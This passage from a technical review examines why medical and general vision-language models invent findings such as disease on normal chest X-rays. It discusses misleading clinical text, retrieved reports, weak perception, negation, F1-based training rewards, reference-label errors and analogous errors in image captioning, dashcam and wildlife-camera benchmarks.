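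Restrepo and colleagues used stronger text. For 1,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, half of them normal, they replaced each patient's report with one from a patient with the opposite label. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%. When they kept the report and replaced the X-ray instead, its answers still matched the report 82% of the time. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference. The accuracy figures combine normal scans paired with reports of disease and diseased scans paired with normal reports, so the errors include missed disease as well as invented disease.

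Misleading text usually pushed models towards the finding it suggested in *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026). Ten models chose one of 12 labels for each of 240 chest X-rays, and misleading context was then added to cases that a model had answered correctly from the image alone. A false preliminary note overturned 78.1% of these answers on average, a false earlier report 60.9% and a false reason for the scan 45.6%. Of the answers changed by misleading text, 74.6% switched to the suggested label. Misleading images or arrows also changed many answers, but only 17.6% of those switched to the suggested label.

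The newest models are also vulnerable to misleading context. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 40 real chest X-rays with two synthetic photographs of patients. One photograph showed a sign of the same disease, and the other showed something similar but mostly harmless, such as ordinary acne in place of chickenpox. The table shows how often models described a significant abnormality that was not in the photograph.

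| Model | Harmless photograph alone | Harmless photograph with X-ray | Matching photograph alone | Matching photograph with X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% |

Adding the X-ray increased fabrications on the harmless photographs and reduced them on the matching ones, although the increase for Gemini 4 Argon alone was not statistically significant. In one case, GPT-6 Astra correctly described pale-yellow nail polish when given only the photograph. When it was also given an X-ray showing fluid around both lungs, it instead described thickened, discoloured nails, a sign of a rare syndrome that also causes such fluid.

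The X-ray is a good reason to consider that syndrome, but it doesn't change what the photograph shows. The model described signs typical of the syndrome as though they were visible in the photograph. Its training was the same in both conditions, so corpus skew can't explain the increase. The false description still drew on associations between signs and diseases that the model learned in training.

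A patient's history may affect report generators and chat models differently. Radiologists often rule out the condition named in the reason for the scan, so a model trained on their reports could learn to answer "Pneumonia?" with "No pneumonia". A chat model trained on exam questions may instead learn to report the condition, because the history in an exam question usually leads to a diagnosis.

### Reports retrieved from other patients

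Some systems search a collection for similar scans and give the model the reports on those scans as examples. *When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 100 MIMIC-CXR studies. For each study, BiomedCLIP selected the three most similar scans from a pool of 400 studies of other patients. LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model, then wrote a report from the new scan and the three retrieved reports. For comparison, it also wrote reports without retrieved reports and with deliberately mismatched ones.

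The third column counts reports in which an unsupported finding also appeared in the retrieved text.

| Reports supplied | Any unsupported finding | Unsupported finding also in retrieved text | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 0% | 0.201 |
| Three most similar | 80% | 76% | 0.402 |
| Three mismatched | 98% | 98% | 0.043 |

A model could invent a finding that is also in the retrieved reports by chance. To estimate how often this happens, Idoko and colleagues compared reports written without retrieval with the text the model would have received. The two overlapped in 18% of cases, far below 76%.

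When supplied with similar reports, the model also copied whole phrases from them. In this setting, 95% of its reports contained at least eight consecutive words that appeared in the retrieved text but not in the patient's real report. The copied phrases included "right breast is absent" and a description of another patient's enlarged thyroid.

Retrieval doubled F1, and in 55 of the 100 studies it recovered a real finding that the model had missed without it. But normal scans have no findings to recover, and for 24 of the 28 normal scans, at least one of the three retrieved reports was abnormal.

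Idoko and colleagues attribute this to BiomedCLIP's similarity scores, which they think reflect anatomy and how the image was taken more than disease. A shortage of normal reports in the pool could also explain it. They don't give the share of normal reports, but if it was 28%, as in the test studies, three reports drawn at random would include an abnormal one for about 27 of the 28 normal scans. On that assumption, the search seems to have been somewhat sensitive to disease, because BiomedCLIP's closest match was normal for 13 of the 28 scans, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

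The mix of reports can also cause this error after training, when the model is used. Nobody retrained LLaVA-1.5, yet disease from a collection of reports appeared in its descriptions of other patients. A hospital could reduce the problem by adding normal reports to the collection, which is much easier than retraining a model.

Filtering the retrieved reports may also help. One filter kept only reports whose findings overlapped enough with the patient's. It removed 61% of the unsupported findings from the retrieved text without losing any of the real findings the text covered, and it removed every abnormal report for the 28 normal scans. But this filter used the correct labels, which a working system wouldn't have. Filtering by image similarity is unlikely to work, because the closest quarter of matches led to fabrications at least as often as the others.

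The experiment used test scans from only 27 patients, and the 76% covers normal and diseased scans together. LLaVA-1.5 is also an old model without specialist training, and a stronger model might copy less.

### Weak perception and negation

Many models get little information from medical images. Without text about the patient, the ten models in *MC-CXR* labeled 8.3% to 35.8% of scans correctly, while guessing among the 12 labels would get about 8% right. In the balanced test by Restrepo and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 67% and 68% from the image alone, and two open models scored at chance.

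Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested MedGemma-27B by replacing each scan, usually with another from the same patient, and asking the same questions. The model's answers changed about as often when labels taken from the reports showed a change in the finding (16.9%) as when they showed none (17.7%). With labels from an image classifier instead, the figures were 37.4% and 12.1%. The model was responding to something in the images that the report labels missed.

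Weak perception doesn't determine which error a model makes. Without a report, MedGemma-27B answered "yes" at least 97.8% of the time for five of the 14 questions. But *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B never reported a pneumothorax in 432 scans that had one. MedVLM-R1 answered "no" to 98.6% of all items.

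A model can also misread a normal scan, for instance by taking a nipple shadow for a nodule. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) lists nipple shadows, fat pads, overlapping ribs and poor positioning among the things that make expert readers suspect an abnormality. A model that made such mistakes would invent disease even if its training reports covered the right mix of patients.

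Models may also report false findings because they handle negation poorly. Models such as BiomedCLIP learn by matching whole images with whole texts. "Pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" share their most distinctive word, so such a model may represent them almost identically. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Introducing negation lowered performance by 15.8% for BiomedCLIP and by 33.2% for CONCH, another biomedical model. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a similar problem when CheXagent searches for X-rays that match a written prompt.

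These tests involve matching images with text, whereas report generators learn to predict the next word, so their training directly penalizes a wrong choice between "a" and "no". An image encoder trained by matching could still pass on features that don't distinguish a collapsed lung from a healthy one, but neither paper tested whether this leads to false findings in reports.

The pattern of fabrications is some evidence against misread negation as a main cause. If models confused "no pneumothorax" with "pneumothorax", they should most often invent findings that radiologists usually mention to rule them out. Pneumothorax is the clearest example in MIMIC-CXR, but the models in HalluCXR often missed it, and RadTex invented it far less often than an effusion.

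### Scores used as training rewards

Developers who use reinforcement learning often reward a report for its clinical F1. This score ignores findings that the model correctly leaves out:

F1 = 2 × correct findings ÷ (findings reported + findings present)

Suppose a model could report one more finding, which has a probability p of being present. Reporting it adds 2p to the top of the F1 fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, which raises F1 whenever p is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.5 therefore gains by reporting a finding that is only 26% likely, even though such reports will be wrong about three times in four. To minimize errors, the threshold would have to be 50%.

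The incentive is stronger when a program calculates F1 for each finding and averages the results, which gives rare findings as much weight as common ones. For a finding with an F1 of 0.1, the threshold is 5%. If a model can't distinguish scans with the finding from scans without it, it scores highest by reporting the finding on every scan, however rare the finding is. This helps explain why Zhao and colleagues found such low thresholds when they optimized this kind of average.

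If training scores each report separately, the effect on normal scans depends on how the program handles zero divided by zero, which is what the formula gives when no finding is present and the model reports none. If the program counts this as 0, a correct normal report earns no more reward than a report that invents an effusion. Counting it as 1, or including "No Finding" as a separate entry, strongly rewards the correct report.

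Researchers have a good reason to use scores that give no credit for correctly reporting that an abnormality is absent. *RadAgent* (2026) points out that with such credit, a stock report full of normal statements can score well while missing the disease. It also notes that F1 over abnormalities has become the usual measure for models trained on CT-RATE.

*CRG Score* (2025) proposes a compromise that gives an empty report and a report listing every disease the same score. To do this, it sets the weights for correct findings (TP), missed findings (FN) and false findings (FP) so that

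(weight of TP + weight of FN) ÷ weight of FP = absent findings ÷ present findings

With these weights, reporting a finding raises the expected score whenever its probability exceeds the average share of findings present in the test set. That share is about 19% in CT-RATE, so a model trained to maximize the score should report any finding that is more than 19% likely. This threshold is far below 50%, even though neither blind strategy has an advantage.

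Developers use rewards of this type. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* trained a model first on F1 alone, reaching 0.514, and then added a reward for wording. *EditGRPO* (2025) tested a bonus for correctly naming a rare condition, which slightly lowered the average F1 across conditions on IU X-Ray. Neither result shows whether the models invented more disease on normal scans.

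*Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) provides more direct evidence that developers can change how readily a model reports disease without changing its training reports. Its model, trained on MIMIC-CXR with a clinical reward, has a setting that trades precision against recall when it writes a report.

Vosoughi and colleagues used a reward to train a model that fills in a checklist of 12 findings. Afterwards, it marked 40.4% of the findings that were present, up from 28.7%, and 30.8% of those that were absent, up from 27.0%. In two runs, it marked an enlarged heart on every image. The training scans came in pairs, one with the finding and one without, so always marking an enlarged heart would be right for one scan in each pair, as would never marking it. The reward therefore didn't favour positive findings, but it also didn't discourage giving the same answer for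 every scan.

Rewards can also make models report less. RadGraph F1 compares the medical terms in a generated report, and the relations between them, with those in the radiologist's report. When *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* used this score as a reward, the model began to write very short reports. *REVA-PO* (2026), by contrast, warns that a model can raise the score by stringing together common medical terms.

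Rewards can't explain every case of invented disease. R2Gen and RadTex often reported disease on normal scans, although both had learned only by predicting words.

### Errors in the reference standard

Some apparent fabrications may be real findings that are missing from the reference standard. Johnson and colleagues explain that the MIMIC-CXR labels come from the report's impression if it has one. If a model reports something that the radiologist described only in the findings section, it can therefore be counted as a fabrication.

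*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) shows that labels can vary widely depending on their source. In a sample of MIMIC-CXR studies, 32.0% of findings sections were positive for support devices such as tubes, compared with 18.0% of impressions. Two people who labelled the studies directly from the images marked devices in 23.9% and 49.1% of them.

Because of such problems, *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) replaced "hallucination" with "automated report-label discordance". The new term is clumsy, but it describes what a comparison between two sets of labels measures.

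Label errors don't always make models look worse on normal scans. Rafferty and Rajan asked two experts to check the labels of 120 MIMIC-CXR images. At least one expert disagreed with the label in 71 cases, and in 61 of those the original report supported the expert. This was especially common when the expert thought the scan should be labelled "No Finding". A model that correctly reports nothing on such a scan is scored as having missed a finding.

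Two studies of commercial software suggest how often an apparent false alarm is a real finding. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 X-rays with their reports and found 5,289 discrepancies. Radiologists confirmed only 35 as clinically relevant findings that the reports had missed. Many more could be real but unimportant findings, which a test like HalluCXR would still count as fabrications.

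In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, radiologists reviewed findings that software had flagged as missing from reports. They confirmed 5.6% of the rib fractures, 9.2% of the lung nodules and 46.0% of the cases of emphysema. Emphysema flagged this way on a CT scan is therefore much more likely to be real than a rib fracture flagged on an X-ray.

Reference errors can't explain all the false findings, since MedGemma invented many opacities even when Lim and colleagues used CT as the standard.

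Radiologists can measure the effect of reference errors directly by grading the original and generated reports against the image, without knowing how automatic scores rated them. *RadRef* (2026) did this for 100 MIMIC-CXR studies, with two radiologists counting false findings and omissions in both reports. Applying the same method to normal scans could show how many of a model's supposed fabrications are visible on the image.

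### Which causes compete with corpus skew

The table lists a test for each cause that leaves the training reports unchanged.

| Cause | Test | Relation to corpus skew |
|---|---|---|
| Leading wording | Ask neutral and leading questions about the same normal scans | Competes |
| Clinical history | Swap the history and keep the scan | Competes, but uses associations learned in training |
| Retrieved reports | Change the share of normal reports in the pool | A form of skew that acts during use |
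| Weak use of the image | Swap the scan and keep the prompt | Allows skew to affect the report |
| Misread anatomy | Edit out the misleading shadow | Competes, unless the model saw too few normal scans to learn how they vary |
| Confused negation | Compare findings that reports usually confirm with those they usually rule out | Competes |
| Training reward | Retrain on the same reports with a different reward | Competes, but can add to skew |
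| Reference errors | Have radiologists re-read the scans | Competes, because the invented disease may be real |

Other causes can also combine with skewed training reports. Suppose a model gets no information from a scan and has learned from its training reports that 30% of patients have an effusion. If it reports only findings that are more likely than not, it will never report an effusion. If it is instead rewarded for F1 pooled over all findings, and that F1 is about 0.5, the threshold for reporting a finding falls to 25% and it will report an effusion on every scan. If it had learned a frequency of 3%, it would report none under either rule. Correcting either the disease-heavy reports or the reward would therefore prevent the error.

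## The same pattern in general image captioning

Vision-language models learn to describe ordinary photographs from captions, much as report generators learn from radiology reports. If models write whatever was common in their training text, they should make the same kinds of mistakes with photos of kitchens and streets as with chest X-rays. The table lists three patterns, each with its closest medical equivalent.

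| Pattern | Ordinary image | Medical scan |
|---|---|---|
| Naming what is common | A table in a room without one | An effusion, because many training reports describe one |
| Naming what usually goes together | A fork beside a plate of food | Collapsed lung tissue beside an effusion |
| Reporting the unusual | A crash on a quiet road | Disease on a normal scan |

Of the three patterns, only the reporting of unusual events closely resembles inventing disease on a normal scan. Tables are common in real rooms as well as in captions, so it is reasonable for a model to guess one. Crashes are rare on most roads and disease is rare in a screening programme, so a model would predict either by default only if its training data exaggerated how often it happens. The other two patterns can still show whether models learn frequencies and rely on them when they read an image poorly.

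### Naming what is common

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people and hand-drawn outlines of 80 kinds of objects. A program found each mention of these objects in a generated caption and counted the object as invented if neither the outlines nor the human captions included it. Both sources were necessary because people leave objects out of captions and use "table" for furniture that the outlines don't cover.

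Depending on the model, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions named an object that was not in the image. All but one of the models invented dining tables more often than any other object. This may be partly because "table", like "opacity" on a chest X-ray, is a broad word that almost fits many things.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded similarity to human captions often made the problem worse. For a model called TopDown, it raised the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

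To find out where the errors came from, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one program to predict the next word of a caption without the image and another to predict objects from the image alone. They then tested versions of TopDown with parts removed. The versions that invented the most objects tended to make mistakes that the text-only program would also make, while those that invented fewer made mistakes more like the image program's. This supports the premise that a model relies on learned wording when the image only weakly guides its text.

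*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) applied CHAIR to five newer models built on large language models. LLaVA named an absent object in 32.7% of its outputs when asked for "a short caption" and in 62.7% when asked for "a brief description", a prompt that produced longer text.

In four of the models, roughly half of the invented objects were among the ten most frequent in COCO. If frequency made no difference, ten of the 80 kinds would account for only about an eighth of the invented objects. The developers had built most of the models' training instructions from COCO images, so Li and colleagues measured frequencies in roughly the same data the models were trained on. But they didn't retrain any model on a different mix of objects.

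They also designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" For each of 500 COCO photographs, three questions concerned objects that were present and three concerned absent ones. They chose the absent objects in three ways:

- Random questions name any absent object.
- Popular questions name the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole collection.
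- Adversarial questions name the absent objects that most often accompany what is in the photograph.

The published accuracy and recall figures imply the following false-alarm rates, meaning how often each model answered "yes" about an absent object.

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 16.5% | 31.2% | 44.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.0% | 45.8% | 50.1% |
| LLaVA | 90.9% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
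| mPLUG-Owl | 92.9% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

InstructBLIP's false alarms nearly doubled when the questions were about common objects instead of randomly chosen ones in the same photographs. This fits the premise that models learn how often objects appear, although a common object is also more likely to be in a photograph but missing from its labels.

The last three models answered "yes" almost every time, even about random objects, so the frequency of the object explains very little of their error. Zhou and colleagues, who studied satellite images, cite earlier work that attributes this tendency to biased training data. A LLaVA model showed the same tendency with chest X-rays in *MedVH*. A model that says yes to almost any question about a photograph could also say yes to a question about disease, even if it wasn't trained on disease-heavy reports.

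Models can also exaggerate the frequencies they learn. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied imSitu, a collection of photographs labeled with the activity and who is doing it. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training photographs of cooking, but a trained model labeled the cook as a woman in 84% of its predictions on new photographs.

On average, the majority gender's share grew by 5.0 percentage points across activities in imSitu and by 3.6 points across objects in COCO. Where one gender already made up at least 70%, its share grew by 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 points for objects. Fewer than half of the activities showed the effect.

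These models predicted labels rather than captions, but always choosing the most likely answer probably exaggerated the imbalance, as greedy decoding can in text. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the models' scores to keep the predicted gender ratios close to those in the training data. This cut the exaggeration by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects and barely changed accuracy. Like the prior-shift correction, it required no retraining.

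This kind of exaggeration doesn't clearly lead models to over-report disease. Each abnormality is absent from most studies in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, so exaggerating the majority would make a model miss disease. But it could make a model over-report findings such as atelectasis, which radiologists seldom explicitly rule out.

More recent papers disagree about whether the language model or the image encoder causes a model to invent common objects. *NoLan* (2026) took POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested the model's image encoder on its own. The encoder detected with high accuracy whether the object was there, so *NoLan* attributed the errors to the language model. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP, the encoder LLaVA uses, was right on only 83.33% of random POPE items, compared with 91.33%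 for LLaVA.

Both results can be true because the encoder and the full model may fail on different photographs. If they do, an encoder that is right 83% of the time will also be right on most of the full model's errors. The encoder's success on those errors shows that the information was available, as it was in the chest CT encoders that Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tested, but it doesn't prove that learned language patterns overrode it.

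LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023. Much newer models also invent everyday content, as Asadi and colleagues found, but their training data are undisclosed.

### Naming what usually goes together

Rohrbach and colleagues noticed that invented objects in captions tended to follow certain words and objects. An invented dining table often followed the word "sitting", and an invented sink often followed "kitchen". Captions of photographs with cats sometimes included a laptop that wasn't there.

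One invented object could also lead to another, such as a nonexistent dog followed by a nonexistent frisbee. When Rohrbach and colleagues blocked the first invented object, the rest of the caption changed 47.3% of the time. Errors in radiology reports can lead to further errors in the same way.

They also tested models on a version of COCO in which no pair of objects from the test captions appeared together in the training captions. The share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for TopDown and from 15.4% to 21.3% for a simpler model. This is closer than a correlation to an experiment on training text, because the models learned from a different selection of captions. But the test photographs also changed, and the new ones may have been harder.

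InstructBLIP's results on POPE are consistent with this, with a false alarm rate of 44.6% on adversarial questions and 31.2% on questions about popular objects. The two sets of questions overlap, though, because very common objects appear alongside almost everything.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) reports that 67.9% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 invented were among the five that most often appear with an object it had named correctly. Some of these matches would occur by chance, because a photograph with several objects allows many possible matches. *Causal-LLaVA* (2025) found that the model's internal representation of a dining table lay close to those of the objects that most often appear with one, which suggests how the associations arise inside a model.

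*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) masked objects in photographs from the models' own training data to test whether the models would still report them. The researchers then retrained only the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into word probabilities and holds about 2% of its parameters. This significantly reduced invented objects in models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Because such a small change to the last step helped, part of the error probably arises when the model chooses words. The masked photographs are a less certain test of co-occurrence, because a model might have memorized the originals.

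*ReactBench* (2026) also removes objects from images and checks whether models still report them. A language model then sorts the errors by whether the missing object is associated with something visible, an activity or the scene. But this model is told in advance that co-occurrence caused the error and only has to choose the type, so its labels can't serve as evidence that co-occurrence was the cause.

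Training associations are better documented for these errors than for any other kind of invention in ordinary images. They apply to normal scans only in part, because the model needs to see one thing before it adds another that usually appears with it. A scan without disease can still contain such a trigger, such as a chest drain left in place after it has removed an effusion, but a healthy person's clear scan has none, so a model would have to invent the first finding for some other reason.

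### Reporting the unusual

People seldom write down what everyone takes for granted. The phrase "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe", according to earlier research cited in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026). A program that learned about human behaviour only by counting such phrases would rank murder as more common than breathing. Linguists call this mismatch between text and the world reporting bias.

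People also leave visible objects out of general image captions. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) compared the objects outlined in COCO images with those mentioned in the captions, and found that people mentioned the most neglected object only about half as often as it appeared. Radiologists do something similar when they leave out normal ribs but describe a broken one.

Kamath and colleagues measured how often training text says that something is absent. They searched for words such as "not", then checked samples by hand to see whether the text denied something about the image. They estimate that about 0.1% of the captions do so in COCO and in LAION-2B, a huge collection of web images. The rate is 1.4% in LLaVA-1.5's training text and 3.2% in that of another model, Molmo.

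They then gave models 800 cropped photographs, each with four statements, such as that the object is not red. Only one statement per photograph was true, so guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o scored 22.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0% and OpenAI's o1 64.7%, while people scored 100%. CLIP models scored between 11.5% and 15.5%, below chance, because they tended to ignore the "not". All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

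Statements that something is absent are far more common in radiology reports than in everyday captions, especially for urgent findings such as a pneumothorax. A shortage of these statements is therefore a more plausible problem for general-purpose models than for report generators trained mainly on hospital reports.

Two further experiments show that this shortage comes from habit and that the mix of training text matters. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under COCO's original instructions, 2% of the captions contained a denial, compared with 52% when the instructions asked for one.

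They also trained LLaVA-1.5 further on two sets of about 26,000 examples. Counting made up 6.9% of one set and 39.0% of the other. Accuracy on a counting test was 50.7% after the first and 54.4% after the second, compared with 49.8% before either.

The counting experiment resembles the missing medical experiment because it varies the share of one kind of example while keeping the total fixed. However, it measures a skill that the extra examples directly trained. None of these results shows a model inventing something unusual because its training text left out the ordinary. Testing that requires images in which nothing unusual happens.

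### Quiet roads, undamaged buildings and empty photographs

Driving videos have a selection problem like that of hospital scans, because people usually save dashcam footage when something has gone wrong. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,142 collisions and 626 other events in MM-AU, a large dashcam collection. Collisions made up 93.6% of the clips, a far greater skew towards abnormal cases than in MIMIC-CXR.

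The researchers built their own test, DashBench, with 1,709 clips that balance collisions against other hazards, and ran 25 models on it. When asked what was unusual or dangerous, models sometimes invented vehicles or events. But every clip contains a real event, so the test can't measure how often models raise false alarms about uneventful driving.

GPT-5 flagged something unusual or dangerous in 97.8% of the clips, but a program that flagged every clip would score 100%. GPT-5 explained the event correctly in only 46.5% of the clips, so in about half of them it flagged an event without identifying what was wrong.

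Models also described some collisions as near misses, so the errors didn't consistently make the scenes more dramatic. When Manalu and colleagues simply asked for a detailed description, no model captured the real event in more than 31.2% of clips, and most models did worse than on any other prompt. Shi and colleagues found a similar split in radiology between full reports and single questions.

Manalu and colleagues also tried three methods that change how a model chooses words, to make it rely more on the video and less on its language prior. Average accuracy for the model they tested changed by between −1.4 and +1.2 percentage points. Either the language prior caused few of the errors or these methods did little to weaken it. The study measured the skew in a public collection, not in the models' training data, so it doesn't link the two.

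*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) did include quiet scenes. Of its 500 photographs of roads in Bangladesh, 55 show no major hazard. Three models correctly judged whether there was a hazard 88.0% to 89.2% of the time, about the same as the 89.0% they would have scored by always answering "hazard". We can't tell from these totals how many of the 55 quiet scenes each model got wrong.

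The models also had to say, in a separate question, whether the risk was immediate, latent (likely to develop later), both or none. MiniCPM-V-4.6 chose "immediate" for 217 images and "both" for the other 283. It therefore reported an immediate risk in all 55 scenes without a major hazard, a false-alarm rate of 100% on that question.

This closely resembles invented disease on a normal scan, but the cause could be the prompt, which was about hazards and listed eleven kinds, along with a category for scenes with none. Al Maruf and colleagues suggest that models may assume zebra crossings and lane markings because these are common in Western images, but they did not measure training frequencies or count how often the models did this.

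Other errors in the same test are hard to explain by what is common in training data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named rickshaws and similar vehicles as the main hazard in 85.2% of the images, but they were the main hazard in only 41.0%. Such vehicles are unlikely to dominate a general-purpose model's training data, so the prompt or their prominence in the photographs is a more likely reason. InternVL3-8B failed to recognize any of the 58 most severe hazards as severe, so a tendency to report danger did not lead it to exaggerate how severe the danger was.

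*DisasterInsight* (Tehrani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite images from before and after disasters, with damage labeled building by building. It keeps unlabeled buildings separate from undamaged ones, a distinction that CheXpert's "No Finding" entry loses. Its damage scores are accuracy, F1 and average error, all of which combine invented damage with missed damage. The models tested were better at recognizing visible damage than at recognizing what a building was for, but this doesn't show how often they reported damage to an intact building.

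The format of a test can also hide false alarms. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticizes MMAD, an earlier benchmark for factory inspection, because its multiple-choice questions don't resemble the open-ended requests of real inspections. A multiple-choice question about a faultless part can show whether a model will pick a defect from a list, but not whether it would mention one in a free description, which is what a report generator does when it invents disease.

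Wildlife cameras provide the clearest false-alarm rates because wind and moving plants often trigger them, producing photographs with no animal. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) tested three animal detection and classification systems on 2,857 of these empty photographs and on photographs with animals.

| System | Animal reported when present | Animal reported in an empty photograph |
|---|---|---|
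| DeepFaune-UK v1.2 | 99.4% | 29.7% |
| DeepFaune v1.5.0 | 96.5% | 11.3% |
| SpeciesNet | 98.2% | 7.4% |

The most common false label from DeepFaune-UK was "cat", which accounted for 188 of its 848 false alarms. In a random sample of 48 of the 848, at least five photographs did contain an animal that the reference labels had missed. If the same share holds for all 848, the true false-alarm rate is about 27%.

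The paper attributes the false alarms to unfamiliar camera sites, a larger list of British species and a detector that passed patches of background to the classifier. It doesn't attribute them to an excess of animals in the training photographs. DeepFaune-UK found more of the real animals than DeepFaune but also reported more that weren't there, as we would expect from a lower threshold. SpeciesNet found more real animals than DeepFaune and reported fewer false ones, so it was better at telling animals from background.

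These systems don't generate sentences, so their errors can't come from captions or a language prior. The same is true of RetinaNet's false alarms on normal chest X-rays.
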